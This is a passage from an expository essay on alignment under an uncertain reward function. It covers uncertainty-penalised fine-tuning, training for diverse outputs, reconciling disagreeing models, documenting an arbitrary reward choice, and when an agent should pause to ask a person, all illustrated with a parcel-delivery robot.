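In an earlier paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), the same three researchers, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, tested a cautious training method that penalizes a model more for changing its answers where the reward is uncertain. For each of seven combinations of language model and reward source, they trained 80 models with this method and 80 without it. Average reward didn't change significantly in any combination. The chance of ending up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5% in the best case, but only from 48% to 41% in another.

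The benefit shrank when the reward was about equally uncertain for all answers, since there was little reason to treat them differently. In six of the seven combinations, a language model supplied a range of possible scores and the researchers defined the true reward as the middle of that range. They therefore assumed that disagreement in those tests was noise around one correct value.

That assumption may hold for random seeds, but it fails for different readings of a task. If a pharmacist wants $k = 20$ and a bookseller wants $k = 5$, the two values reflect different preferences, not noisy measurements of their average. A variance penalty on the parcel plans also depends on the arbitrary zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$, P scores 60 and Q scores 56.4, but after the 30-point fee P scores 30 and Q scores 39.8. No rule based on disagreement can detect an error that all the candidates share, such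 as the bias toward lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found in their ensembles.

### Spreading behaviour over the candidates

Instead of looking for one compromise, an agent can vary its behaviour so that each plausible reward function gets something it rates highly. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to do this. The model produces $n$ answers to the same prompt, each reward function counts only the answer it likes best, and training maximises the average of these best scores:

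$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, \dots, y_n \sim \pi}\Big[ \mathbb{E}_{R} \big[ \max_i R(y_i) \big] \Big]$$

If all $n$ answers were alike, some reward functions would reward none of them, so the model learns to vary its answers. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that when the reward functions are equally likely and each rewards a different single answer, the best policy gives all those answers equal probability for any $n$ of at least 2.

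More probable reward functions get a larger share of the model's output. If three reward functions have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the formula in the paper gives their highest-scoring answers 61%, 35% and 3% of the output when the model makes two attempts ($n = 2$). With $n = 5$, the shares are 41%, 33% and 26%, because more attempts let the model also try answers that suit the less likely reward functions.

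One test of this method used two reward functions that were exact opposites. The first rewarded a sequence of all odd numbers if the last number in the prompt was odd, and all even numbers if it was even. The second rewarded the reverse. The two rewards average to zero for every answer, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training. With the new method, it learned to produce both kinds of sequence, each about half the time. In a mathematics task with four preferred answer lengths, the trained model covered all four without losing accuracy.

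The method also beat pessimism in a test with unreliable judges. Each mathematics problem had eight judges, but only six, three or one of them had the right answer, and the model wasn't told which. Spreading was more robust than ordinary training, taking the lowest of the eight scores, or subtracting their standard deviation from their average. Taking the lowest score helps little when the judges have different answers, because no answer can satisfy them all.

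Whether someone can choose among the results matters a great deal for the parcel robot. A robot that picks P, Q or S at random averages 56.8 points over the three values of $k$, while one that always follows Q averages 60.3. Picking at random would also break three parcels on a third of runs, which no pharmacist would accept for the sake of diversity. But if the person can watch simulations of all three plans and choose one, the average rises to 64, because each person gets the plan that is best for them. The theory covers single choices, such as one answer to a prompt, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot that makes a long series of moves.

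Some mixing can still make sense over many runs. If the robot follows P on a third of its runs and Q on the rest, its largest average regret falls from 8 points to 5.3.

### Making the candidates agree

Statisticians who study predictive multiplicity have tried to remove the disagreement between models. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, start with 25 good models and find the pair that disagrees most. They take the cases where one model's predictions are clearly higher than the other's and use held-out data to see which model is less accurate there. They move that model's predictions towards the true outcomes and the average of all the models, but only if this reduces its error. Then they repeat the process with other pairs.

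On four data sets, including COMPAS, this reduced the disagreement rate by between 91% and 99.8%. The effect on accuracy ranged from a 0.7% loss to a 2.6% gain. Agreement did little to correct errors the models shared, so the researchers developed a separate correction for those.

The procedure uses labelled outcomes to show which model is wrong, and reward functions have no such labels. The nearest equivalent is the person's choices between runs. If the person has chosen Q over P, the designer can correct the candidate with $k = 20$. Without such evidence, reconciliation can only move the candidates towards their average, which again gives $k = 11.7$ and plan Q. It would also remove the disagreement that gave the designer a reason to ask the person.

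### Is it arbitrary to pick one?

A designer can avoid all these rules by choosing $k = 10$ and telling nobody. The argument against this comes from decisions about people. Suppose one model refuses someone a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved. Black, Raghavan and Barocas, whom Haghighat and colleagues cite, call this a "crisis of justifiability". The lender can't defend the refusal by pointing to the model's accuracy. Similarly, if a pharmacist whose parcels arrive broken asks why the robot used $k = 10$, the designer can't justify the choice by pointing to the task statement.

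This gets worse when one company installs the same reward function at every depot. A pharmacist with a careless robot can't switch to a depot that uses a different $k$, and everyone with similar needs suffers the same loss at once. Haghighat and colleagues warn that relying on only one good model can reinforce systemic blind spots. A shared function needn't increase the average loss, however. Depots that each picked $k$ at random would serve just as many customers badly, and one function is easier to inspect and correct.

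The robot does have to choose, as people usually reply, because refusing would leave the parcels in the depot, which nobody wanted either. But the need to choose doesn't justify hiding the choice.

As an example of an open choice, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner in their Catalan data the lowest risk score from any of their 78 models. They argue that an inflated score harms the prisoner, who can hardly contest it, so doubt should count in the prisoner's favour. Each score still comes from one readable model, unlike an average.

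The rule wrongly predicted reoffending for 28% of the people who didn't reoffend, compared with 43% for single models chosen for accuracy alone. But it missed 31% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17%. These error rates let people see the trade-off, even if they disagree about whether it is a good one.

A designer can do the same for a reward function. The record should list the candidates and the test that admitted them, the decision rule, the units and baseline, and the people who would bear the loss if the choice were wrong. It should also name someone who can change the choice. The pharmacist can then object to something specific, though the record doesn't make $k = 10$ correct.

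### When to stop and ask

The regret matrix gives a rough estimate of the time lost by acting without asking the person. If the three values of $k$ are equally likely, plan Q loses 3, 0 or 8 minutes, or 3.7 on average, which is also the most that a perfect answer could save per run on average. A question that takes the person five minutes saves more time than it takes by the second run, and over 100 runs it saves about six hours. If the candidates' largest regret were only a few seconds, the designer should not ask.

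Averages are a poor guide when a mistake can't be undone. The robot can make up for a slow run tomorrow, but it can't repair a broken vial, so a small chance of breaking one may justify asking a question even when the average alone would not.

Asking the person is also worthwhile when reasonable decision rules lead to different plans. With returns measured in minutes, P is best under the worst-case rule and Q is best under the regret rule. Further analysis can't settle this, because the choice depends on how much risk the person will accept. The same is true when the best plan changes with the units and nobody has a good reason to prefer one set of units.

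The robot should also stop when it meets something that none of the candidate reward functions covers. Every rule here works only with the listed functions, and none of those would make the robot keep quiet near sleeping patients. The robot in Lavaland avoided lava only because lava produced unfamiliar measurements.

While it waits, the robot needs a default action, which depends on the choice of baseline. If the person has already approved plan P for ordinary days, the robot can follow P until the answer comes. If even P might do serious harm, it should stay in the depot.
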